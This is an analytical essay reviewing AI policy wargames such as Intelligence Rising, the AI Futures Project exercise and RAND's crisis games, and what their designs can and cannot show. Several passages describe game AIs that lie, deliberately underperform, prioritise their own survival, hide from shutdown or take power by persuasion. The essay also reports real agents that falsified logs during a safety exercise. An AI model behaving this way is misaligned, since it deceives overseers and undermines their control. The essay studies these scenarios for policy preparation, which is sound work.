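The three facilitators were Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher. After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form describing what happened and rating how far each of eleven themes had featured, but they did so for 17 of the 43 games. They also wrote a report for the client for about a quarter of the games. A fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not run any of the games, gave each facilitator their own forms to refresh their memory. Working alone, each facilitator then wrote answers to three questions: what policymakers need to know, what kept happening, and how their own views had changed. Saeri then led a session where the three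 grouped their notes into themes.

Having the three write separately first was sensible, because it stopped the most confident person from setting the agenda. But they had been exchanging lessons for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers would be. The method also produced few counts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say things happened in "most games", "quite a few" or "a large minority", which readers can't check against a record. They acknowledge these problems, including that they designed the game, ran it and wrote the study.

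### What kept happening

Players formed blocs along national lines. The facilitators introduced the Chinese government and the Chinese company as separate teams, but their players spent most of their turns at the same table, planning together without being told to. The American side was less united. The US government spent its early turns trying to win over the companies and often had to offer concessions such as lighter regulation. US companies also acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did.

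When research was public, the companies almost always began to race. They spent a lot of time persuading governments that AI safety mattered, while putting most of their own talent into making AI more powerful. Near the end, they rushed to finish the missing safety work and tried to get governments to pay for it. Governments usually responded to problems that had already arrived. Some players were still working on misinformation and data protection while the companies were automating jobs on a large scale or pursuing radically transformative AI. In the study's example game, global stability starts at 7 out of 10 and falls to 2 or 3 by turn 4.

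Theft was among the most common events. Teams stole one another's algorithms or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and the victims often found out only at the end of the game. Surprisingly often, one bloc led in research while the other led in cyber power, so a late theft could erase the research lead. Partly for this reason, several teams often reached radically transformative AI on the same final turn.

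Each of them then rolled separately to see whether its system was safe, and the story ended badly if any system failed. If each system has a 70 per cent chance of being safe, the chance that all of them are safe is 70 per cent with one system, 49 per cent with two and 34 per cent with three. A government that tries to avoid a monopoly by helping a second company catch up may therefore make the last turn much more dangerous.

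In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, usually with a cyberattack and sometimes with military force. Only a few games included nuclear weapons, which were also rare in the Cold War games. Taiwan often came up because it makes most of the world's advanced chips. In around a third of the most recent games, computing power was the main reason for China's moves against the island. Losing the chips slowed AI progress without stopping it, and made everyone more hostile.

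The facilitators think the attackers were responding to a real problem. If a rival is about to gain a decisive and permanent advantage, a government may expect to lose its independence. It then has only terrible alternatives to a negotiated agreement (a poor BATNA, in negotiators' terms), and an attack may look like the best of them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that a good outcome often requires an agreement that the winner will leave other states their autonomy and their form of government. That promise is hard to believe, because by the time the winner has to keep it, nobody may be strong enough to enforce it. They say the necessary checks would require access to each country's most sensitive technology.

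No team in the study ever delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost all games. Some players did pause development earlier, before reaching AGI or CAIS, to leave time for checking safety, and the study reports that this often prevented a catastrophe. If real governments behave similarly, a treaty should set its stopping point well before the most valuable systems exist.

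In some games, the governments took strong action on safety in the first few turns, then moved on to other goals. Negotiations that began only in the final turns, under time pressure, usually failed.

### What the rules may have produced

Some of these results were built into the rules, most clearly the slow government response. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies race ahead and cause problems for states to deal with, unless governments act early. A government team also gets only two policy actions in two years. It is reasonable to assume that governments will be slow, given how long regulators took to catch up with cars and social media, but the fall in global stability results largely from that assumption. The score's drop from 7 to 2 therefore shows officials what the designers expected, but it isn't evidence that it will happen.

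Some of the differences the study reports between the United States and China also come from the game's rules. The study reports that complete nationalisation of AI companies is easier in China, but the facilitator makes a US government team that tries it pass extra checks, which represent opposition in Congress and lawsuits from the company. It also reports that American elections disrupt long-term plans, but the rules hold an election every two turns and use a die to help decide the winner. A negotiator might well agree with both points, but the game isn't independent evidence for them.

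Dice also decide how the game ends. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observe that in virtually all of the races they describe, humanity's survival depends on a dice roll, which they think everyone should find unacceptable. This is a powerful way to end a class, but the designers chose to include the roll to represent their uncertainty about whether safety methods would work. Even players who cooperate well usually have to roll, and designers with more or less confidence in those methods would set different odds.

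The players' refusal to delay is harder to dismiss, though the rules encouraged it. A team can only win with AI by developing it, and if it waits, another team may win first. According to Intelligence Rising's slides, teams must assign all their talent every turn, so a company can't stop work, though it can switch to safety projects. The game also ends after a few rounds, so a team gains nothing by delaying on the last turn, whereas a real company that delays for a year still has a business the next year.

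On the other hand, players behaved similarly in an earlier version of the game that had no formal victory conditions. Avin and colleagues found that in almost all of those games, players kept putting all the resources they could into more advanced technology, even when its value was unclear and earlier advances had already proved destabilising. The victory conditions therefore can't be the whole explanation. The technology tree may also contribute, because players can see a row of locked technologies and may want to unlock the next one.

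The facilitators could easily test this by giving half of their groups the normal rules and the other half one extra condition, under which all four teams win if the last turn ends with global stability at 5 or more and no unsafe AI. If players with a shared way to win still never delayed, the result would be much stronger evidence about how people behave, because the game's rules would be less likely to explain it.

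The designers also deliberately made AI progress in the game faster than they expected it to be in reality, so that players would leave thinking it might be quicker than they had assumed. They say so in every debrief. AI then advanced so quickly after 2020 that the game's pace proved more accurate than the designers' own estimates. That was partly luck, and the game's two purposes, exploring possible futures and raising awareness of catastrophic risk, still conflict. McHugh's advice to pick a single purpose applies here, because designers who adjust the future to make an impression on players learn less from watching them live through it.

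The choice of teams also limits the results. In the free-form years, the designers tried other roles and found that actors without advanced AI research, or direct control over it, could do little to change the outcome. That was a good reason to concentrate on the main powers, but a facilitator who believes that small countries don't matter will tend to rule that their actions fail. Once the designers had removed these roles, later games could not test the finding. Britain, which is trying to broker the Manchester Compact, would not have a team in this game.

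The blocs are probably the result least influenced by the rules, because players formed them after hearing that the teams were separate. But they may be better evidence about the players' beliefs than about China. Most of the players were European or American, and many were more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones. Players usually portrayed the Chinese government as steady and at least as careful about AI safety as the American government. The facilitators' memories can't show whether real leaders would act in these ways.

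### The missing evaluation

The team planned a more rigorous study of what players learn. CSER describes surveying players before and after the game and observing them during it, and promises publications "shortly". Technology Strategy Roleplay's *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2024) lists a paper in preparation on how the game changes players' attitudes, knowledge and behaviour. The 2024 version of the facilitators' study, by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, cites this work as forthcoming from a group including Lara Mani, one of the game's designers. The work does not appear to have come out by December 2026.

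Until it does, the evidence on players consists of the facilitators' impressions. The facilitators saw large changes of belief. Players became readier to discuss extreme outcomes that they might have found too speculative for a professional meeting, humbler about planning after other teams wrecked their strategies, and more aware of how much depends on computer security. These changes are believable, and roughly what one would hope for from a good four-hour exercise. But the facilitators spoke to players only during the game and just after it, and they had no control group.

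Players reportedly tended to start out concerned about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, and to finish concerned about catastrophe. This shift may come from the order of events in the game. The technology tree puts more powerful systems in the later turns, so any attentive player would make the same shift. A survey a few months later could show whether the new concern lasted outside the game.

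The best-documented changes of attitude are among the facilitators, who have become much more worried that an AI race could lead to war. They are researchers in Britain and the United States who are committed to Western values, but they say they have also grown more willing to accept China "winning", especially if an agreement protects the autonomy of Western states, because they think that would be far better than a global catastrophe. This substantial change of view may be wise, but the three facilitators reached it partly by spending hundreds of hours in a game where their own rules made races dangerous and their own rulings decided what China could do. That should worry anyone who runs the same game many times, and it is partly why the designers want to recruit facilitators with different backgrounds.

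None of the published work measures the other possible benefits. Nobody scores the deals players make in Intelligence Rising, so the game can't show that they negotiate better. No ministry or company has reported changing a plan because of it. Technology Strategy Roleplay lists the lack of a full impact evaluation among its risks and says it intends to bring in outside experts. That would also help keep the designers from being the only judges of their own game.

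### Since 2023

In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", a set of options for governing advanced AI drawn from the growing research on the subject. The study excludes every game that used it. Comparing the two versions would be useful because government players in the older one struggled to think of inventive regulation. If players with the policy tree act earlier and global stability holds up better, then part of the problem was a lack of ideas, which a ministry can fix by briefing its ministers. If stability falls just as fast, the cause is probably the limit of two actions and the pace of the technology.

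The teams have also changed, and by March 2025 they could include companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*. This corrects a weakness the designers had noticed: their corporate teams were all giants, while smaller firms were producing many of the best systems. Games usually took four to five hours. Gruetzemacher told Axios that attempts to make a much shorter version had failed, and that people playing online tended to get distracted and answer their email. Both are serious obstacles for senior officials, who rarely have a free afternoon. He wanted to bring the game to Washington, particularly to members of the Trump administration.

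The charity is still small, with an income of £306,497 in the year to April 2025, according to *Technology Strategy Roleplay*, its entry in the Charity Commission's register. It has also worked on Science 2030, a newer game about the next five years of AI in scientific research. SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* advertises a session on the game with speakers from the charity, Google DeepMind and a British government research agency.

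A documentary also called *Intelligence Rising*, shown in London in June 2026, has now brought the name to a much larger audience. The charity granted £150,000 to the production company, Nice Light, in October 2023, and helped to design and adjudicate a series of "high-stakes" games as part of the same project. According to SXSW London's *Intelligence Rising* (2026), the players of a wargame in the film include the American general Stanley McChrystal, the former head of the British Army Patrick Sanders and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The festival credits Marc Warner, an AI company founder, with designing that game, so its rules may differ from those of the 43 games.

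The film-makers are raising money to run wargames for decision-makers in the United States and elsewhere. In their appeal, Creative Visions' *We can make AI's hardest decisions feel real*, they say everyone would sleep better if every government had played a version. They may be right, and a film featuring famous generals is a good way to interest ministers. But ministers can't judge from the film whether playing would help them, because an editor chose which few minutes of each game to show.

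## What does it add when someone plays the AI?

Intelligence Rising uses dice to settle whether an AI system is safe. The AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit that forecasts AI development, runs a tabletop exercise in which a player acts as the AI. The group became known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI helps to build better AI and becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. In the exercise, players explore other ways that scenario could go. The person playing the AI can bargain, refuse an order or lie, so the other players have to decide how far to trust the AI.

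### An afternoon as the AI

According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, the group has run the exercise more than 30 times. It takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people. Past players include researchers from the leading AI companies, congressional staff and journalists. In the scenario, play begins in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any person, and China has stolen it and is running its own copy. The designers start there because they think it is the last point they can forecast with much confidence, and they expect governments to consider extreme moves soon afterwards. Most games end with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Every game has cyberattacks, some have an invasion of Taiwan, and a few end in a third world war.

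In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler describes playing the AI. He sat at a table with about a dozen players, including a US president, a chief of staff and one man who represented everybody working on AI safety. Each half-hour round stood for a few months. Adler's character became more capable as the rounds went on, including at training its own successors.

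Before making any plans, Adler rolled dice to determine the AI's goals. The designers leave this to chance because they believe nobody yet knows how to make an AI behave as intended. The roll can produce goals that suit humanity, conflict with it, or do some of both. Adler's AI wasn't evil, but it would put its own survival above doing right by humanity if it had to choose.

The other players may not know the result of the roll, and the AI's behaviour can mislead them. In one game that players still talk about, the Western side's AI had good goals, but whenever the humans tried to get more out of it, it horrified them by announcing that it was deliberately underperforming. Its player explained afterwards that it had been ensuring a smooth transition. In another game, the AIs had bad goals but refused to build more powerful successors because they did not expect to be able to control them.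 The AIs held back in both games but had good goals in only one, so holding back was a poor guide to an AI's goals.

Obedience is weak evidence of trustworthiness too. Suppose, for illustration, that there is an even chance that the AI is trustworthy. A trustworthy AI follows orders 95 per cent of the time, and an untrustworthy one that is hiding its goals follows them 90 per cent of the time. After the AI obeys an order, the chance that it is trustworthy rises from 50 per cent to only about 51 per cent.

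Players tend to hand power to the AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz played OpenAI's chief executive in an early version of the game in November 2024 and describes it in *AI 92 Behind the Curve*. At one point OpenAI tried to raise its concerns about the AI with the president, but that player was distracted by geopolitics. Mowshowitz concluded that people will delegate to any AI that appears helpful, because they expect to lose to someone else who does. The game ended well, but only because the dice had given the AI almost ideal values. Players can therefore mistake luck for a good strategy, unless the facilitator asks in the debrief how the same decisions would have turned out after a different roll.

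### When Washington wants a pause, and when Beijing does

One player took part in two versions of the exercise that differed mainly in which government was alarmed about AI. In the first, the US administration was more worried and more competent than the designers expect, and it led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. The pause held, and the humans won easily. In the second, called "Optimal China", the worried and competent government was in Beijing, and it considered both a catastrophe and American dominance unacceptable. The AIs won that version easily, with the other human players behaving as they expected their real counterparts to.

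The first version resembles AI Futures Project's own policy proposal. *AI 2040* recommends "Plan A", in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of *AI 2040*, says in *Introducing Plan A* that the plan depends on a joint system of AI regulation with China.

The two results make sense given each side's BATNA, its best alternative to a deal. Suppose the benefits of safe superintelligence are worth 100 points in total (the numbers are again invented). Without a deal, the United States wins the race and takes all 100 points, unless the AI takes over and both countries get nothing. A deal removes the risk of a takeover and divides the points between the two countries.

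If Washington puts the risk of a takeover at 50 per cent, racing is worth an average of 50 points to it, so it should accept any larger share. China gets nothing from a race it expects to lose, so even a small share is an improvement. The two can therefore agree on any American share between 50 and 100 points. But if Washington puts the risk at 10 per cent, racing is worth 90 points, and China can get 10 at most. That is still better than nothing, but a Chinese government that refuses to live under American dominance will turn it down. If China insists on at least 30 points, no deal is possible until Washington thinks the risk is above 30 per cent.

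China's own fear of AI doesn't improve its position in this example. The best way for its negotiators to get a better offer is to change Washington's estimate of the risk. This was hard in the game because the AI sought power but kept within some ethical limits, and the American companies' safety tests mostly looked for flagrant misconduct, which this AI avoided. A test that exposed the AI's real aims might have helped China more than any concession.

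China tried to improve its alternative to a deal by putting all its resources into catching up on computing power, but play began only about nine months before superintelligence. Allies might have helped, but they were hard to find even in the first game. Economic partners such as Brazil would not support China's counterproposal to the American deal because they were afraid to oppose the United States. At one point in "Optimal China", missile strikes destroyed much of the world's computing power, which made Taiwan's chip factories more valuable. For example, if Taiwan adds 3 units a month to a world total of 100, and strikes destroy 70 of those 100, Taiwan's monthly output rises from 3 per cent of the total to 10 per cent. A government able to threaten those factories would gain leverage, though at a terrible risk.

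Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, replied that China's position was rough but China could have played more boldly. He would like to see whether it could win by pressing harder for a deal early. The example supports him, because racing is worth less to the leader while it could still lose. If Washington gives itself a 70 per cent chance of winning the race and still puts the takeover risk at 10 per cent, racing is worth 63 points (0.7 × 0.9 × 100). Washington could then offer China up to 37 points in a deal, enough to meet China's demand for 30. A few months later, when the American lead looks secure, Washington would have no reason to accept the same proposal.

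This is a good lesson for any negotiator who represents the weaker side, whether or not the game predicted anything. But two games are very little evidence about real governments. The AI's goals may have differed between them, and a pause that only had to last an afternoon did not have to survive a change of president. *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's list of questions for further research, asks how often agreements like this decay. It also says that the group knows much more about AI than about the politics of AI, and invites others to study how China's leaders would see such a deal. Until somebody does, the China in the game is mostly an outsider's guess, much as the Soviet Union was when Americans played it in the Cold War games.

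### Versions for executives and campaigners

The Endgame is a larger and quicker game that the AI entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix designed for a conference attended by AI executives. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* describes a trial run in Berkeley in early 2026, as seen by a game designer who took part. About 40 people played three rounds in teams such as OpenAI, the US government, China, "Capital" and "The Public", and three of them played "The AI". The United States and China went to war early on. The Public could do little except complain for two rounds, then attempted a coup that the game never resolved. An earlier version included a European Union team, which Phoenix dropped because its players had too little to do.

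Teams could attempt anything, and the game master decided what happened. No rule limited how much a team could do in a turn, so players could not tell whether building chip factories in Texas would use up their whole move or part of it. Some players thought the AI team was a conscious superintelligence, and others thought it was criminals misusing a powerful model. That difference matters in a negotiation because a government might offer criminals immunity or money, and neither would obviously interest an AI.

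The designer who attended wants to give teams limited supplies of chips, talent and capital, and to have the AI's players start out able to do little but watch. Those players would gain abilities as the companies released better models, and nobody else would know exactly how strong they had become. These changes would make the choices clearer but the game slower to teach. Another person who had played both games thought The Endgame taught about as much in an hour and a half as the AI Futures exercise did in more than six hours. That is only one person's impression, but a shorter game would probably be easier to get a minister to attend.

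Sentient Futures, a group concerned with the welfare of animals and other sentient beings, adapted the AI Futures exercise for 19 leaders of the animal movement, who played it in Warsaw in September 2025. In four rounds over three hours, they took the roles of governments, AI companies, meat producers, alternative protein makers, campaigners, funders and the media. The list of roles does not include an AI. Instead, the organisers announced after the second round that American companies had built artificial general intelligence (AGI).

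The scenario began in January 2029, when China was promoting an AI-run system for raising caged chickens at home and in Africa. Campaigners protested in several African regions, but the chicken was cheap and plentiful, and people kept buying it. The US government banned cultivated meat in the first round. A pause agreement between the United States and China soon collapsed, and by the last round the two countries were close to war. Governments cared far more about food supplies than about chicken welfare.

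One episode shows how AI can change a negotiation without taking part in it. Vegan employees at a large AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in farming, and the strike worked at first. Once the company had AGI, it could replace them, and the government ordered it to fire them. The strikers' power had depended on the company having no good alternative to their labour, and they lost that power in a single turn. Unions and professional bodies could also learn from this.

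The players in Warsaw said they had been "woefully underprepared" and that familiar campaigning methods had no time to work. Sentient Futures drew practical advice from the game, such as building relationships with AI companies and preparing for sudden large donations. However, it called its forecast amateur and said that next time it would make players spend more of their actions on animals and fewer on the AI race. Both versions of the animal game ended in a confrontation between the United States and China, but the rivalry came from the exercise the organisers had adapted, so the repetition is weak evidence that animal campaigners will face it.

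### Playing a mind more capable than one's own

Adler immediately saw the main problem with playing the AI: "I'm not actually a superintelligence". Adler's plans were probably worse than a real superintelligence's would be. If the facilitator judges them as written, the AI will be too weak and the humans may leave too confident. If the facilitator lets weak plans succeed because a smarter AI would have thought of better ones, the AI becomes as powerful as the facilitator believes it would be. The players then learn the facilitator's belief but may think they discovered it themselves.

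The result of a game in Washington depended on how capable the players thought a superintelligence would be. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes players who included well-known AI thinkers and current or former officials. The AI rebelled openly, and the humans took a few months to shut it down worldwide by unplugging the servers. By then, a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end, most of the players agreed that it would find some way to outmanoeuvre everybody, so they judged that they had lost. Nobody had to explain how it would do this. A group with a lower opinion of superintelligence could have made the same moves and decided that it had won.

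Persuasion causes the same difficulty. Mowshowitz found that a game's course depended heavily on when AI became superhumanly persuasive. Others at the same conference thought humans are already near the limit of persuasiveness, which he considered absurd. In "Optimal China", AI advisers helped to take over by influencing the humans who relied on them, but the player who reported the game was unsure whether real AIs would be that persuasive. If a facilitator rules that an AI has persuaded a president, the person playing the president has to act convinced, even if nobody has said anything convincing.

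Designers can reduce the problem by having several people play the AI, as The Endgame does. In an older game, The Treacherous Turn, all the players together act as a hostile AI and the game master controls the humans (Kokotajlo, 2023, *The Treacherous Turn is finished! (AI-takeover-themed tabletop RPG)*). A team can follow more conversations and notice more mistakes than one person can. The facilitator could also show the team the humans' secret moves, as if the AI had broken into their computers. Some designers may prefer to use a language model instead. But none of these methods produces a plan that no human would think of.

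It would be more honest to treat this as a limit and have the facilitator write down before play what the AI can do at each stage, especially how persuasive it is. Two groups could then play with different assumptions and compare their results. The early rounds are more credible than the late ones because the AI is still closer to human ability and its player faces problems that people understand, such as whom to obey. In "Optimal China", the AI followed OpenAI's published rules for its models, which put principles such as human rights first and the operator's written instructions second. When a power struggle broke out inside an American company, control of the computers and the authority to write those instructions became important. A government can check who has that authority now without first settling any argument about superintelligence.

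### What players say they learned

All the evidence about what these games teach comes from the people who played or ran them. The AI Futures Project says that many participants found its exercise helpful, and *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* adds that reviews "have been positive". Nobody appears to have published a comparison of players' knowledge, attitudes or negotiating skill before and after any of these games. The people who write about the games were mostly already interested in AI risk, and players who were bored or annoyed have less reason to post an account. Adler and some of the Warsaw players say the experience changed their thinking, but their accounts do not show that they would now negotiate better or that their organisations have better plans.

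The AI Futures Project wants to build an online version that millions of people could play. When it announced the idea, one volunteer pointed out that the group had published very little about how the exercise works. An online game would need fixed rules for many of the decisions a facilitator now makes on the spot. If the group published those rules, critics could see exactly how persuasive and capable the game's AI is.

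## What do officials learn from rehearsing an AI crisis?

In RAND's AI exercises, the players sit together as one government's crisis committee, receive alarming news and argue about what to advise. Nobody plays the AI or a foreign government, and the exercises take half as long as the AI Futures Project's. According to Girven, who works on the exercises at RAND, the team ran nine scenarios a total of 52 times in about a year, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of sessions.

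### Two hours and two turns

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format, which RAND based on its older Day After exercises. Ten to 16 players take part without preparing. They usually play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet members and agency heads who advise the president in a crisis. Each player represents the interests of a post, such as secretary of the Treasury, but may depart from them and need not imitate anyone who has held the post.

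In the first turn, an expert briefs the committee on an unfolding crisis and answers questions. The facilitator, who plays the national security adviser, leads a discussion of aims, options and likely consequences, and the committee recommends a course of action to the president. In the second turn, the news gets worse or stranger, and the committee repeats the same steps. The facilitator then asks the players to reassess their first decision. In some sessions, the players also work backwards from the crisis to what a government could have done to prevent it.

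The crisis is always set 12 to 18 months in the future. Unless the briefing says otherwise, politics and technology are much as they are today, so players don't have to learn an invented world.

RAND writes both turns in advance, so the committee's advice in the first has no effect on the second. One advantage is that nobody has to rule on whether an attack succeeded, so the facilitator's opinions can't decide the outcome. Another is that different groups face almost the same problem. But players never find out whether their advice was good. If a committee recommended sending the fleet against an innocent country, its only feedback would be what colleagues said in the last few minutes.

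A notetaker records the discussion, and RAND's analysts compare several runs and sort the notes into three lists. "Key issues" are the judgements the argument depended on, such as who launched an attack. "Capabilities" are things the players wished the government had, such as a way to trace an AI system to its owner. "Playbooks" are plans they wished somebody had already written. The notetaker also records needs that players only implied, so the lists depend partly on the analysts' interpretation.

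Smith and colleagues mainly want to learn from the players, not teach them. They think AGI's effects are so uncertain that the US government is unlikely to deal with it through laws passed in advance, and that policy will probably develop through a series of crises. If so, it makes sense to collect good ideas about crises beforehand. But an exercise built for that purpose may not be the best way to train the players.

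### Who attacked Los Angeles?

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a huge cyberattack on the United States takes over autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. The committee has to advise the president before anyone knows who is responsible. In all four runs, the players' advice depended heavily on whom they suspected.

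| Suspected attacker | What players thought the response required |
|---|---|
| China | Treating the attack as an act of war, and moving first to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | A broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks before the AI spreads |

The United States can't easily mobilise against China and ask for its help in the same week. Some invented numbers show how much the best choice depends on how likely China is to be guilty. Suppose the only suspects are China and a rogue AI. Mobilising is worth 80 points if China is responsible, and asking for its help is worth 80 if the AI is, but each is worth nothing in the other case. Protecting American systems without committing to either course is worth 50 points in both cases.

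If the committee thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that China did it, mobilising is worth an average of 48 points and waiting is worth 50, so the committee should wait. At 65 per cent, mobilising is worth 52, so a small change in an intelligence estimate can move the committee from taking precautions to preparing for war. The threshold is 62.5 per cent if mobilising against the wrong country scores zero. But threatening an innocent nuclear power would do real damage, and if that mistake scores minus 100, the threshold rises to about 83 per cent. A reliable answer about the attacker would be worth 30 points to a committee that would otherwise wait, because it could then choose the response worth 80.

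The players reasoned similarly. They asked for much faster ways to trace AI-enabled attacks and, in the meantime, looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

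The designers withheld the attacker's identity, so it isn't surprising that players wanted to know it. The more useful result is that the players' responses were incompatible. This suggests that a government should decide before an attack, while people are calm, how confident it needs to be to act against a suspect.

A week later in the scenario, the committee learns that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking control of factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals. Players in every run wanted to strike back but did not know how, and their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. In one run, somebody pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone network too, so the committee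 might not be able to coordinate anything.

The players also disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to help, perhaps even by destroying machines that could become dangerous. Some thought this would wreck equipment the country needed and make the crisis worse. The two groups that discussed the question did not settle it, but they agreed that the government would need a clear message.

The proposal to shut down infected machines had practical problems that a minister might not think of. The government doesn't have a good list of such machines, private companies own most of the relevant systems, and many robots come from abroad. Some players suggested building physical off switches into the machines, because an attacker who controls the software could disable a software switch. Others worried that letting the state turn off so many products could threaten security and civil rights.

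Current or former government principals and staff took 17 of the 50 places in the four runs, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere took the other 33. In the third run, 11 of the 12 players were analysts, nine of them junior, while in the fourth all 11 players came from government. The main requests came up in every run, so they don't seem to depend on who was playing, but they may depend on the script, which was almost the same each time.

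The scenario is less speculative now than when RAND ran it in 2025. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. The agents tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, which would make an attack hard to trace.

### A deal that nobody can refuse

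*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of another RAND scenario, in which players must decide whether to race China or come to terms with it. The committee first hears that China's leadership will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has passed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks for direct government support.

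Players who worried most about falling behind recommended slowing China down or speeding up American companies. Those who worried more about the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. The split also depended on how players defined AGI and whether they thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage. Players who expected such an advantage wanted to act so quickly that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures.

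This resembles the disagreement in the AI Futures Project's games, where the US's estimate of the risk determined how much it should offer China. In those games someone played China and could reject the offer, but in Two Moonshots, players who favour an understanding with China only have to persuade their own colleagues. They can finish the game without learning what China would ask for in return or whether it would believe the offer.

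No one plays the company either, although it wants money and so has an obvious reason to exaggerate. Players realised that they needed to check its technical claims and China's timetable, but they had no company executive to question. A designer could easily give one player a confidential brief as the head of the company, with the true test results and the least support the company would accept. Half an hour of bargaining with that player would teach the committee something about negotiating with AI companies.

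Bargaining with colleagues is still worth practising, because most negotiation exercises leave out the work of persuading one's own government. RAND's format gives players two hours of this practice. But players can agree on a position that no other government would accept, and they would not find this out from the exercise.

### Three European cabinets and a national champion

The players in RAND's European exercises were much closer to power. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. RAND Europe ran the programme with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

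The crisis concerns FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the players' government has publicly backed and funded. Criminals are using it for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safety constraints and publishes its weights, so anyone can download and run it without the developer's permission.

In the first turn, the government has some power over FlowGPT's developer because it can withhold money or restrict access to the model. It loses most of that power in the second turn, because criminals can switch to the rival even if the developer cooperates fully. If the cabinet shuts FlowGPT down, the country loses its national champion and the attacks continue.

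Officials first argued about whether they were facing a national crisis or an unusually bad run of cybercrime. They also struggled with their ties to the developer, because acting against it meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company, or at least supervised it badly. They had no independent way to test the model and had to rely on the developer's own account of its risks. They disagreed about whether to share intelligence on the attacks with a few trusted allies or more widely, including with possible adversaries.

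Afterwards, the officials wanted independent experts who could test AI models, a review of which national systems were most exposed, and international arrangements that could start working quickly. They preferred specific advice for the people most at risk over broad public warnings. They also wanted developers to share more information, and thought governments could use public funding and contracts as leverage.

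In this scenario, a government has more leverage over a developer before it pays, because it can refuse to provide funding until the developer shares its test results. Once a minister has stood beside the chief executive at the launch, withdrawing the money would also hurt the minister politically. Any government that plans to support a national AI company could therefore write reporting duties into the first contract.

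The officials also asked for agreed thresholds so that they wouldn't have to debate what they were facing. The Cold War allies' three-stage procedure had not prevented that debate, so thresholds would probably work better if based on something officials can count, such as the number of hospitals offline for more than a day. With a phrase like "severe national impact", the cabinet would still have to debate whether it applied.

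### More scenarios, longer lists

RAND has since combined its exercises into larger sets. One synthesis covers 26 games on loss of control, held between June 2025 and February 2026, in which social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control might all collapse. The games' five scenarios include a cyber crisis, energy problems in Europe and on the Korean peninsula, and one on business and civil society. Another synthesis draws on 17 games held or set in Europe between October 2025 and February 2026. The two sets may overlap, so the total may be fewer than 43 games.

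These syntheses extend beyond Washington and cyberattacks, but players are still asked which issues, capabilities and playbooks matter in a crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists the same kinds of things, including better biological surveillance and closer monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread.

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven games played between June 2025 and April 2026 by former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers. Players faced a Chinese influence campaign that exploited Americans' anger about AI, especially over lost jobs and safety, and then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. They could not easily tell protest from foreign interference, and struggled to decide who was responsible in time to respond. They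 also noticed that state and local officials might face the campaign first, without clear communication from Washington.

RAND says players concluded that hostile messages worked because people already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. This may well be true, but nobody in the game represented the public, and the scenario had already established that the campaign exploited real grievances. The players' conclusion is therefore an expert opinion, and a survey or an experiment would test it much better.

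Players in very different scenarios made similar requests. Those fighting rogue agents wanted to analyse AI models quickly, those in Two Moonshots wanted to check claims about AGI, and the European officials wanted to test FlowGPT for themselves. This agreement is probably the series' best evidence about how to prepare, because independent testing would help in all of these crises and a government can start building the capacity for it without knowing which one will happen.

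However, players didn't have to give up one request to get another. The Robot Insurgency report ends with seven main capabilities and five playbooks. Few people in a simulated catastrophe will say that the country has enough backup systems. RAND could get more useful answers by giving each committee a fixed budget at the end and asking what it would buy first. Smith and colleagues do plan to give some future players the capabilities that earlier ones asked for and see whether they help.

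### From the exercise to the ministry

In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA held a four-hour exercise in which more than 50 specialists from government and AI companies worked through a cyber incident involving an AI system. This let the people who would need to warn one another in a real incident practise doing so, which would be impossible if the companies were only described in a briefing. CISA planned from the start to use the exercise to write a playbook for sharing information about such incidents, and published it in January 2025.

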